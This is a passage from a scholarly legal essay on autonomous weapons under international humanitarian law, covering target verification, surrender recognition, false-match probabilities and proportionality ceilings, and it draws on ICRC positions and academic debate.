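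Rare false matches, such as the 0.004 expected among the civilian cars on the road, are harder to classify. A strike on one of those cars is possible and, in a sense, foreseeable. But the ICRC's example of an indiscriminate attack involves civilian vehicles that "could reasonably be expected" to trigger the weapon, and odds of about one in 250 hardly fit that description. A human gunner could well do worse in the dark. Still, the ICRC gives no figure, so an officer cannot tell how unlikely a mistaken strike must be before it is no longer reasonably expected.

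The burden on the officer is heavier in practice. A shell lands within a minute or so, which leaves little time for the scene to change. Over an hour, a family could return home or a convoy of refugees could turn onto the road, and the officer has to consider both possibilities. This extra work comes from the decision to launch a weapon without knowing its target, so it seems fair to require it of the officer.

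### Can anyone finish verifying a target before launch?

Sari argues that activation is the wrong moment for most precautions, however carefully the user predicts. He divides the verification of a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was judged. He calls the last task individuation. For example, establishing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives is a separate task from establishing that a shape on a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

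His case rests partly on the wording of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and partly on court decisions. In 2009 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to let Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, justify attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place. The chamber wanted to know who the targets were in each incident.

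Before launching a Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set how close a match the weapon needs. The weapon then detects a signal, checks the match and singles out one radar. Sari concludes that the machine performs part of the legal duty to verify targets. Anyone who insists that only people may perform this duty must therefore either conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, as the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti do, or accept that machines may carry out some of the verification. The ICRC does not regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful, so Sari thinks it has to give up its categorical claim.

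The ICRC may have an answer to this serious objection. Suppose a navy activates a weapon in a stretch of sea where the only vessels are enemy warships. The commander does not know which ship the weapon will hit, but has good grounds to believe that any ship it could hit is a military objective. Since the law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets, not to be certain, that may be enough. To guard against abuse, the ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. This reasoning is much harder to apply to the road, because civilian cars use it and the officer has to rely on the munition to distinguish them from launchers.

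### Can a programmer plan an attack?

At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commands could realistically carry the duties in Article 57(2). State practice has since moved away from that view, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. Sari quotes the British military manual, which extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The manual's test is whether a person has "any discretion in the way the attack is carried out".

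In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen extends the duties to people much further from the battlefield. He includes those in a weapon's "research, production, review, and approval processes" among the people who plan or decide upon an attack. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target in bad weather. The pilot neither sees the target nor checks the intelligence, and relies on the targeting staff, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Many people already share in planning such a strike, and Jensen thinks recognising all of them leaves no gap in accountability.

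Article 57 is hard to apply to every engineer because it refers to people who plan or decide upon *an attack*, with objectives that someone can verify. The engineers who built the munition's profile had no such objectives to verify. If the duty applied to them, they would either have nothing to do under it or breach it just by doing their jobs. Bruun and colleagues report that participants at the Stockholm workshop generally accepted that the duty to take precautions does not, on its face, concern a weapon's development. Some nevertheless thought that states must build weapons in ways that let users take precautions later, including cancelling an attack. Others regarded built-in safeguards as features for a commander to consider when choosing a weapon.

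Loading the criteria for a particular mission is different. Suppose a data specialist at brigade headquarters decides, the evening before, which radar signals the munition will accept and how closely a vehicle must match. The specialist knows about the road, the enemy unit and the village, and these choices affect what the munition will hit. Under the British test, the specialist has discretion over how the attack is carried out and is helping to plan it. If the specialist only types in values that the officer chose, the officer is doing the planning.

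A person's job title matters less than what they know and decide. A manufacturer's engineer who adjusts the profile overnight for the next morning's operation is planning an attack, but an officer who helped write the general software years earlier is not. The hardest cases fall between these two, such as an engineer who updates the signal library for every brigade each week during a war. This engineer knows the enemy and the region but no particular attack, so Article 57 probably doesn't apply. That is troubling if commanders load each update without looking at it, because then nobody with duties under Article 57 has considered what changed. Whether a programmer could be criminally liable for the result is a separate question.

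### Does the law require a human to judge?

The ICRC's answer on timing depends on its premise that people must make the legal assessments, which Jensen rejects. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis before force is used but does not require a human to perform it. Machines might one day do it as well as people, or better, so he thinks the law should require the "best application possible" of its rules, not the "best application humanly possible". He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". In Ney's view, the aims of the treaties are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human control is one useful means to them.

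Jensen accepts that states may not use a weapon that cannot apply these rules, and he leaves open when machines will be able to. His argument therefore offers little support for using a munition that recognises launchers but cannot weigh civilian harm. It also relies heavily on the fact that diplomats in the 1970s didn't say the analyst must be human. They had little reason to say so, and their silence therefore proves little either way.

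The ICRC replies that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through human decisions and actions. People must therefore decide whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must judge in context whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

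Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical tasks from the legal ones so neatly. A munition that compares a signal with a stored profile and requires a certain level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are both parts of the duty to verify. The law also treats people and objects as civilian in case of doubt. In his view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level puts that rule into effect, although it does not experience doubt as a human does. Whether the level is high enough is then a question about the quality of the system.

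Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac trace the disagreement to two views of IHL. Some states and experts see it as law about effects, which allows any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to evaluate and judge. The first group thinks human involvement makes up for technical weaknesses that engineers may eventually overcome, while the second would require it however good the technology became.

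Two years later, Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support, inform and implement parts of their legal assessments, but only within limits. Workshop participants argued for a limit because some rules specifically address humans, accountability cannot pass to a machine, and some judgements depend too much on context to turn into technical indicators. They also cited the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. The experts did not agree on where the limit lies, and their discussion is evidence of informed opinion more than of settled law.

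Who owes a duty is a separate question from who carries out each step. An employer who must check that ladders are safe can use a testing machine, but must decide whether the machine is good enough and is responsible for the result if it isn't. Sari agrees that the law of targeting binds humans whatever they delegate, and the ICRC agrees that machines can carry out some of the steps. Both could accept the munition over an empty desert, because people have already decided that this type of launcher is a lawful target.

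The ICRC and Jensen would disagree about a weapon that decided for itself that a hotel had become a barracks. The ICRC would object however accurate the weapon was, because a machine would be deciding what counts as a military objective. Jensen would allow it if the weapon applied the law well enough.

Sari thinks the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires people to take part when they can feasibly verify it more reliably than the machine. If the radio link is working at 05:41 and the officer has ten seconds to look at the picture, the officer may be obliged to look even on Sari's reading.

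## Can a lawful target be defined in advance?

Even if machines may carry out part of the verification, people have to describe beforehand what the weapon may hit. This target profile can also fit things that are not lawful targets and still meet the rule of distinction, as long as everything that fits it within the permitted area and period is a lawful target when the weapon strikes it. For example, a profile for tanks may also fit a bulldozer if the nearest bulldozer is a hundred kilometres away.

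Profiles fall short of this for two reasons. A weapon may mistake one thing for another, such as an excavator for a launcher, or it may correctly identify something that is no longer a lawful target. Better sensors reduce misidentification, but they cannot detect a change of status that leaves no visible trace.

### Objects that stay military and objects that do not

Both conditions in Article 52(2), an effective contribution to military action and a definite military advantage, depend on the circumstances at the time. An enemy warship or air-defence radar usually meets both throughout the fighting. The ICRC puts tanks, armoured personnel carriers and fighter jets in the same group. Such objects are also easier to tell from civilian ones.

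Suppose soldiers requisition a bakery van at 05:00, drive it to the front and return it at 05:40. According to the ICRC's analysis, a requisitioned vehicle contributes to military action only while it is in military use, and destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring a military advantage. The van has the same outline and engine heat at 05:35 and 05:45, so a target profile based on those readings cannot include it at the first time and exclude it at the second. A time limit would work only if someone knew in advance when the soldiers would return the van.

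Buildings raise the same problem more slowly, for instance when a headquarters staff moves out of a hotel. Purpose, meaning intended future use, is harder still to judge, because the attacker has to work out what the enemy plans to do with a bridge, for example. Article 52(3) also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that objects normally devoted to civilian purposes are not in military use. Sari recounts a 2005 judgment on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept an unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been there. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A programmer who listed "hotels near the front" as targets would be relying on the same sort of guess.

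Even an object that is military by nature can fail the second condition. A burnt-out launcher keeps its outline, but destroying it again brings no military advantage. The munition over the road would not attack the wreck, because its profile also requires a radar signal and wrecks do not transmit. Sari makes a similar point about the Harpy, which identifies a target by the same hostile emission that puts it in the target class. According to the manufacturer, the Harpy breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. A weapon that recognises vehicles by camera, by contrast, has to rely on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones.

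The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. This would be a real military constraint. Nathan Wood (2025) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. Under the ICRC's rule, an army could still attack such vehicles while they were military objectives, but only with weapons that a person aims. Since the same van may carry ammunition forward and casualties back, it seems sensible to require a person to check the vehicle before attacking it.

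### Who counts as a target

People are harder to define as targets than vans because their status can depend on their intent. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera could record the same scene whatever the motive, but a thief acting for personal gain keeps that protection, while one who means to help the enemy loses it for the duration of the act.

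In *Targeting People* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that legal categories of this kind are too fluid for sensors to capture. She says detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a target, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. She compares such profiles to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism. Critics objected that those patterns did not match the legal definitions, even though people reviewed the evidence before each strike.

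Wood thinks programmers can build in the Article 50(1) presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Where fighters wear no uniform, he argues, human soldiers often have to hold fire until someone commits a violent act, and a weapon could follow the same rule. It would respond only to people using arms in a way that makes them targets, such as aiming at friendly troops. A cautious program would treat lookouts, porters and people reporting positions by phone as civilians, even though some of them are lawful targets.

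This would make the weapon miss many lawful targets to spare people who might be civilians, which is the right priority. Hard cases would remain, such as a shopkeeper who points a rifle at looters while soldiers happen to stand behind them. Uniforms make the task much easier, and Wood says machines can already recognise them, but soldiers do not always wear them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* describes Russian troops operating in civilian clothes, and quotes the retired Australian general Mick Ryan on Russia's use of scouts in civilian dress, some of them unarmed.

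### Recognising surrender

A soldier who is a lawful target at one moment may not be a few seconds later. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) treats surrender as an ethical question and leaves the legal question to others. Sparrow assumes that a weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones, but argues that it may still fail to recognise when soldiers surrender, because it must also identify what they are doing. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Some soldiers only pretend to surrender, which is a war crime if they use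 the pretence to kill. A weapon that held fire whenever soldiers raised their hands would be easy to exploit, because they could do so each time it came near and resume fighting when it left.

Wood replies that the law does not require this much. Soldiers have to express their surrender clearly, and their enemies do not have to guess their intentions. He says machines can reliably recognise patterns such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and that some autonomous platforms already do so. Sparrow's doubts about perception have certainly become outdated. He wrote in 2015 that even the best computer vision systems could not reliably recognise objects in real time while moving through varied surroundings.

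His point about context has held up better. The ICRC observes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to shoulder it. Programmers could make the weapon hold fire whenever it detects a white flag or an ambiguous movement, but every such instruction makes the weapon easier to fool. The severity of this trade-off depends on how often a system misses real surrenders by soldiers who are muddy, half hidden or visible only from above at dusk.

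The answer also depends on how good the system has to be. Sparrow sets out three possible standards. A weapon might have to match the actual record of human soldiers, who are sometimes negligent, or match soldiers who make every reasonable effort. Or it might have to come close to perfection, on the grounds that people who surrender have a right not to be attacked and machines have no obvious upper limit on their performance. Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept the lowest standard, since any weapon that beat it would save lives. Someone who thinks soldiers owe each surrendering enemy a real effort should ask for at least the middle one.

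Sparrow considers several ways around the problem of recognising surrender. All units could carry electronic beacons that signal surrender, but militias would not have them, and soldiers who lost theirs might be unable to surrender. Limiting weapons to targets that are firing would work, but the enemy would soon learn to stop firing when one was overhead. He prefers to confine the weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to see. Tank crews typically reverse the turret, open the hatches and climb out. Submarines surface and fly a white flag. There is no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat.

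Sparrow also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A heavy torpedo may run for as long as forty minutes, and its target could surrender in that time. He thinks hitting a ship that had surrendered would then be a tragedy but not a war crime, because someone checked the ship before firing. The munition over the road flies for almost exactly as long before its strike at 05:41, but nobody looked at the launcher before 05:00 to see whether its crew had surrendered. The crew do have some accidental protection, because the launcher no longer fits the profile if they switch off the radar and get out.

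### Recognising the wounded

Under Article 41, wounds or sickness protect a soldier from attack only if they leave the soldier unconscious or too incapacitated to fight back. The ICRC notes that such people may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. A simple target profile could easily classify that movement as an attack. Visible injury does not reliably show that a soldier is unable to fight, either. According to AI Frontiers, drone footage confirms that Russia has sent wounded soldiers back into combat, some of them on crutches or in wheelchairs. A weapon programmed to spare everyone on crutches would therefore spare some active fighters, but ignoring crutches would lead it to kill some people who could no longer fight.

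Wood responds that the law requires different things of different attackers. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear who is helpless, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, and may attack on the information reasonably available. Likewise, what users of an autonomous weapon must be able to recognise would depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. Wood expects recognition to improve as the technology does.

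The comparison with a pilot suits a weapon that strikes from high altitude. A small drone hovering a few metres above a trench has a view more like an infantry soldier's, so by Wood's reasoning its users should meet a higher standard. An army arguably should not be able to avoid that standard by ensuring that nobody watches the video.

### The case for banning weapons that target people

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It recommends a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed or used to attack humans directly. It adds that using such weapons in swarms or on a large scale could amount to denial of quarter if they cannot recognise and spare people who are out of the fight. Denial of quarter is the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Sparrow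 is less sure that this crime would apply, and thinks the answer depends on whether the rule obliges armies to safeguard the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

The main precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ban covers mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. States have drawn similar lines for other weapons. The ban on cluster munitions exempts submunitions only if, among other conditions, each is designed to find and engage a single "object". A 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not the use of lasers against equipment. That ban came before anyone had fielded the weapon, and the ICRC thinks such early bans have worked best. It credits the mine treaty with a vast decrease in victims but concedes that some military powers have been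 reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

These precedents show that states can write a workable rule that protects people more than objects, but they are weaker evidence that autonomous weapons need one. A mine triggered by a weight of ten kilograms cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and may remain active for years after the war. A drone that searches one trench for twenty minutes and responds only to enemy uniforms has neither defect. Like the mine, though, it may kill someone who is trying to surrender, and the ICRC's case for a ban relies heavily on that danger.

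The ICRC also argues that a ban would fit current practice, because armies now use autonomous weapons against objects. That account of current practice may already be out of date. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If the report is true, states can no longer ban these weapons before anyone uses them.

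A ban on targeting people would not cover the munition over the road, which targets a vehicle, even though its strike would probably kill the crew. Brehm supports such a ban but considers it insufficient, partly because many of the same objections apply to weapons aimed at objects.

### The reply: regulate the use, not the weapon

Wood thinks much of this debate is misdirected. Rifles and bombs cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians either, so the law requires the people who use them to choose the right place and occasion. Warships have no civilian counterparts that could reasonably be mistaken for them, and an incoming missile can only be hostile. An anti-tank weapon that detects engine noise might strike farm or construction machinery, so its users must check whether any is nearby. A narrower target profile would reduce such mistakes, but Moyes points out in a paper for Article 36 that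 a very narrow one may miss genuine targets.

This reply succeeds for a narrow profile in a place without civilians, and even a crude profile may be enough in a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. The ICRC itself would allow autonomous weapons where civilians and civilian objects are absent. Brehm worries about how armies create such places, because once an army has declared a zone clear, anyone still inside may have to prove that they are not a target.

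Wood imagines an attack on an enemy command centre in a city, in a building that also holds five to ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that using the drone respects distinction, because the attacker directs it at the command centre, and that the law requires the attacker to choose it over the bomb.

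Critics can answer that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone selects her as a target. If each selection is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the drone's strike on her is an attack on a civilian. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks, and the person here attacked a building. His conclusion is appealing in this case because the drone spares lives and the building is a lawful target. It does not apply to the road example, because that road is not a military objective and the officer can direct the attack only at the vehicles on it. If the munition hits a farmer's car, it has hit nothing the officer was entitled to attack.

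### Counting false matches

How much a limit on time and area helps is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the army also owns a cheaper munition that checks only the launcher's outline and wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles. An officer sends it for three hours over a road that carries 40 civilian vehicles an hour. The expected number of false matches is

40 × 3 × 0.005 = 0.6.

If the errors are independent and no genuine target comes first, the chance of at least one false match is

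1 − 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.45.

A munition that correctly identifies 199 of every 200 civilian vehicles therefore has a 45 per cent chance of hitting one. If a launcher appears after 90 minutes for the munition to strike, only 60 civilian vehicles will have passed by then, and the chance of hitting one falls to 26 per cent.

If the officer allows ten minutes on a road with six civilian vehicles an hour, one vehicle passes on average, and the chance of a false match is about 0.5 per cent.

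The limits also affect how likely a match is to be genuine. If a launcher appeared in 100 of 300 three-hour missions, and the munition always recognised it but recorded matches instead of attacking, it would log 100 launchers and about 180 civilian vehicles. Only 36 per cent of its matches would be genuine, which would not meet even Norway's standard that a target must be more likely than not to be lawful. In 300 of the ten-minute missions, with a launcher appearing in only 30, there would be one or two false matches, and about 95 per cent of matches would be genuine.

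All of this assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often share a cause. The ICRC says that the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures can affect how sensors and algorithms perform. Suppose the cheaper munition makes no mistakes on clear nights but wrongly matches 5 per cent of civilian vehicles in fog, and that one night in ten is foggy. Its average error rate is still 0.5 per cent.

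| Conditions | Civilian vehicles passing | Error rate | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road, three hours, average rate | 120 | 0.5% | 45% |
| Busy road, three hours, clear night | 120 | 0% | 0% |
| Busy road, three hours, fog | 120 | 5% | 99.8% |
| Quiet road, ten minutes, average rate | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Quiet road, ten minutes, fog | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Averaged over many nights, the chance of a false match on the busy road is now about 10 per cent, lower than before. But the errors all occur on foggy nights, averaging six per foggy night. An officer who sends six of these munitions into the fog should expect most or all of them to hit civilian vehicles. The law requires a judgement about a particular attack, so the average over all nights is of little use when the officer knows the night is foggy.

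Other shared causes work the same way. A munition that wrongly attacks only excavators may make no such errors on most roads but many on a road that leads to a quarry. An enemy who learns which outline triggers the munition can reproduce that outline on purpose.

Limits on time and area reduce the risk to civilians even when the estimated error rate is wrong. If the munition mistook every civilian vehicle for a launcher, ten minutes on the quiet road would still expose only about one vehicle, against 120 on the busy road. A test result gives no such guarantee, because it may not hold in untested conditions. But a strict limit makes the weapon less useful. If the launcher is equally likely to appear at any moment in a three-hour period, a ten-minute window has only a one in 18 chance of catching it. The officer could send 18 munitions in succession, but civilians would then face the full three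 hours of risk. To shorten the window without reducing the chance of hitting the launcher, the officer needs better intelligence about when it will move.

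## Can civilian harm be weighed against military advantage in advance?

A munition that hits only lawful targets can still kill civilians nearby. The proportionality rule requires someone to compare the expected civilian deaths with the military advantage, and with an autonomous weapon they must do this before they know where it will strike.

The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) thinks people can sometimes weigh civilian harm against military advantage in advance. He divides the comparison into three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do these at different times. For instance, a general can rely on an analyst's casualty estimate without knowing how to produce one. How far ahead people can judge proportionality then depends on how quickly each of the three results goes out of date.

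### Estimating civilian harm

Armed forces already do much of this work by formula. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe the American procedure, called collateral damage estimation, in *Out of the Loop*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons. Analysts consider a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of, and how likely civilians are to be inside. A Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus for training analysts lists the tools, including a casualty worksheet and tables of "collateral effects radii", the distances at which a weapon may cause unintended harm.

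A much simplified version shows how such an estimate works. Suppose the launcher stops beside two houses, each home to a family of four. Going by the previous evening's report, there is a 30 per cent chance that each family has stayed. Anyone inside would have a one in two chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is

2 × 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.2.

The expected number is four if both families are at home and zero if both have left. Engineers can measure the blast and the strength of the walls years ahead, but the most important number here is the chance that someone is home, which can change overnight. Zając thinks software could match or outperform human analysts at this task because most of it is physics. That is plausible for the blast, but a munition's camera cannot see through a roof, so its software would still have to use the 30 per cent from the evening report.

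An expected number of deaths also does not show how the risk is spread. A strike that will certainly kill two people has the same expected number of deaths as one with a one in five chance of killing ten. The calculation above also leaves out indirect harm. If an attack on a bridge also cuts a city's electricity, people may die days later because they cannot call an ambulance. The ICRC says attackers must count such deaths if they are reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place. Zając suggests storing the locations of essential infrastructure, such as power stations, in the weapon's memory, since these locations rarely change. This would help less with equipment that moves, such as a generator a clinic has recently borrowed.

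### From an approval threshold to a ceiling

Schmitt and Thurnher stress that a casualty estimate cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate, because it contains no information about military advantage. In American practice, they explain, the estimate determines who must approve the attack. The more civilian harm analysts expect, the more senior the approving commander must be, and that commander weighs the harm against the military advantage.

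For years the United States also set "non-combatant cut-off values". A strike expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off needed higher approval. The Pentagon removed the values from its method in 2018, and told Defense Daily that the change was among the lessons of its campaign against Islamic State. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing in another Defense Daily article that the values forced commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method.

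A limit on civilian deaths stored in an autonomous weapon works differently from an approval threshold. When analysts expected fewer deaths than the threshold, a commander still had to decide whether the attack justified them. An autonomous weapon strikes if its estimate is below the stored limit, so whoever sets that limit must do all the weighing before launch. An army that copied its approval thresholds into its weapons would turn a rule about who decides on an attack into permission to kill up to that number of civilians.

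Schmitt and Thurnher think a commander could lawfully program a weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for attacking a tank, provided that a person had first judged this level to be generally proportionate. They admit that the choice would be very subjective, but the law requires only a reasonable judgement, not an exact one. Because military advantage depends heavily on context, they say the limit must be either "very conservative" or adjustable. In a high-intensity war, they think accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable. If the fighting no longer justified even that, the commander should not launch a weapon whose limit is fixed.

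Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, also assigns the weighing to the commander who authorises the attack. In a 2015 post on Völkerrechtsblog, she rejects the idea that programmers would have to provide for every possible situation in war. In her view, the legal test is whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have used the weapon in that situation. Her test applies to the decision to launch, but a reasonable commander would still have to consider how the situation might change before the strike.

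### Estimating military advantage

Military advantage is harder to determine in advance than civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves point out that destroying a command post brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank firing on friendly troops is also worth more as a target than the same tank far from the front.

Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, called this the greatest difficulty with proportionality when he spoke at an ICRC expert meeting in 2014. He could imagine a machine assessing the risk to civilians if states agreed on objective formulas. But the military advantage of an attack "constantly changes" with the commander's plans and with what both sides do. Sassòli accepts that people may set a weapon's parameters from far away and well before the attack, as long as the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. But he thinks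 the weapon needs constant updates about operations and plans unless the expected effects on civilians are nil or clearly negligible. He is therefore much less willing than Schmitt and Thurnher to rely on a fixed ceiling, even a cautious one.

The ICRC adds that expected civilian harm and military advantage both depend on when and where the strike happens, which nobody knows when the weapon is activated. Because the ICRC's test covers every foreseeable strike, a fixed limit on civilian harm would have to be low enough for the strike with the least military advantage, such as one on a launcher that has fired all its missiles and is driving away.

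Zając's proposal partly meets this concern. Commanders would put a "price tag" on each class of target in a given sector and revise it every few days. This value would reflect only the general benefit of depriving the enemy of, say, a tank. Any extra value a particular tank had at a particular moment would count as zero, which would make the weapon more cautious than a soldier who knew about that extra value. Zając concedes that even the general benefit may disappear if the tank is abandoned or the enemy is about to surrender.

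The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom Zając quotes, objects that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that this may be impossible years ahead but is often possible an hour ahead. Otherwise nobody could lawfully fire a torpedo, which also takes time to reach its target. He thinks each judgement of a target's value has an "expiry date". A railway line that matters to the enemy's supplies today will probably matter tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

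This is a good answer to Wagner, though it suggests that revising every few days is slow for all but the most general benefits. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say that states still have to decide, among other questions, how far in advance legal evaluations may be made.

### Judging what is excessive

Even with perfect estimates, there is no common unit for comparing dead civilians with a destroyed launcher. Some scholars have tried using grids. One that Zając describes grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and labels each of the nine combinations proportionate or excessive. Zając notes that people then have to argue about what "moderate" means.

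Louise Doswald-Beck, another legal scholar, has said it is impossible to state how many civilians a factory is worth. Zając agrees that nobody can give an exact number, but thinks reasonable people can agree on clear cases. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank would nearly always be excessive, while killing one usually would not. This supports a low ceiling on civilian deaths, which keeps the weapon away from the disputed cases in between, but it gives little help in choosing between a ceiling of five and a ceiling of fifteen.

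The judgement about excessiveness may nevertheless stay valid longer than the two estimates. If two civilian deaths were acceptable for a certain benefit yesterday evening, they probably still are at 05:41, provided that the strike still brings that benefit. Deciding beforehand may also reduce bias. Zając imagines a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead and, perhaps without noticing, lowers the estimate of civilian deaths to fit the limit. Software has no such motive, but commanders also tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans, and a commander who does so when setting the limit affects every strike made under it.

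The law also requires attackers to take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, so staying under the ceiling is not enough. In the example, the estimate of 1.2 deaths is below the ceiling of two, so the munition would strike the launcher beside the houses. Waiting until the launcher had passed them might endanger no civilians, but a munition programmed only with a ceiling would not wait.

### An attempt to write the rule as a formula

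Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), propose a targeting system with the legal tests built in. For proportionality, it treats an attack as lawful if

H / M ≤ p,

where H is the expected civilian harm, M is the expected military advantage, and p is the most harm that the law would accept per unit of advantage. Separate tests check for treaty violations, compare ways of reducing harm, and choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage.

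People would still have to make many of the important judgments. Commanders would enter their goals as minimum levels of military advantage. Human annotators would score many possible attack outcomes, for example by how far each serves military advantage or protects civilian lives, and software would learn from these scores to rate new outcomes. Someone would also have to choose p, and Kwik and colleagues do not explain how. They present a structure for such a system and leave the technical details to later work.

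One proposal is for neural networks to estimate civilian harm and military advantage, and for explicit rules to apply the legal tests, so that people can check the reasoning. An investigator could see that the system had divided a harm score of two by an advantage score of ten and compared the result with a limit of 0.2, but might not be able to find out why the network had scored the advantage at ten.

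### Which attack does the advantage belong to?

Suppose the officer's own air force plans to bomb the river crossing at 06:00, and the launcher could shoot down a two-seat aircraft. The officer has an improved munition that can estimate civilian deaths, and allows it to strike if its estimate is no more than two. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając cites, would weigh the lives of enemy civilians against the lives of one's own soldiers at roughly one to one, so a limit of two deaths, one for each crew member, is at least not arbitrary.

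Suppose, for illustration, that destroying the launcher is worth ten units of advantage while the launcher threatens the raid and three units otherwise, and that p is 0.2. The ceiling in the formula is then 10 × 0.2 = 2 units. Most of the ten units come from the raid, which other people will carry out with other weapons.

Whether an officer may count a strike's benefits to a later raid depends on whether the raid belongs to the same attack. Ten states and the US military's law of war manual assess advantage across the attack as a whole, and the statute of the International Criminal Court refers to the "overall" advantage. But almost any strike looks worthwhile if the attacker may count its contribution to winning a campaign. The ICRC guards against this by requiring the attack to be a finite event with connected strikes, though the event may include the use of ordinary weapons. A strike on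 a launcher to clear the way for bombers an hour later would probably count as part of the same attack as the bombing.

However, the same advantage must not justify several sets of deaths. Suppose six munitions are clearing the road, and the commander would accept two civilian deaths in total to get the raid through. If each munition has a ceiling of two, together they could make strikes with twelve expected deaths. Dividing the total equally would give each munition a ceiling of one third, but that would stop the strike beside the houses, which has 1.2 expected deaths, even if the other five munitions had harmed nobody. A shared running total would leave less of the allowance unused, but the munitions would have to communicate with one another.

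### When someone calls off the raid

At 05:20 the air force cancels the raid because of low cloud over the crossing. At 05:41 the munition detects the launcher beside the two houses, estimates 1.2 civilian deaths, and strikes because its limit is still two.

The launcher is still a lawful target, and destroying it would help the army a little because the launcher might threaten a later raid. But the advantage has fallen from ten units to three, so the acceptable harm is now only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 expected deaths, and the strike is excessive on the officer's own scale. Neither better sensors nor a more accurate casualty estimate would have prevented this mistake, because the munition stores the limit of two expected deaths but not the military advantage that justified it.

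The cancellation does not by itself make the launch unlawful, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect. Zając compares the situation to a submarine crew acting on old orders while out of contact. The comparison is fair if nobody could have foreseen the change, but air forces often cancel raids because of the weather.

An officer might try to allow for this by averaging. If one such raid in five is cancelled, the average advantage is

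0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6,

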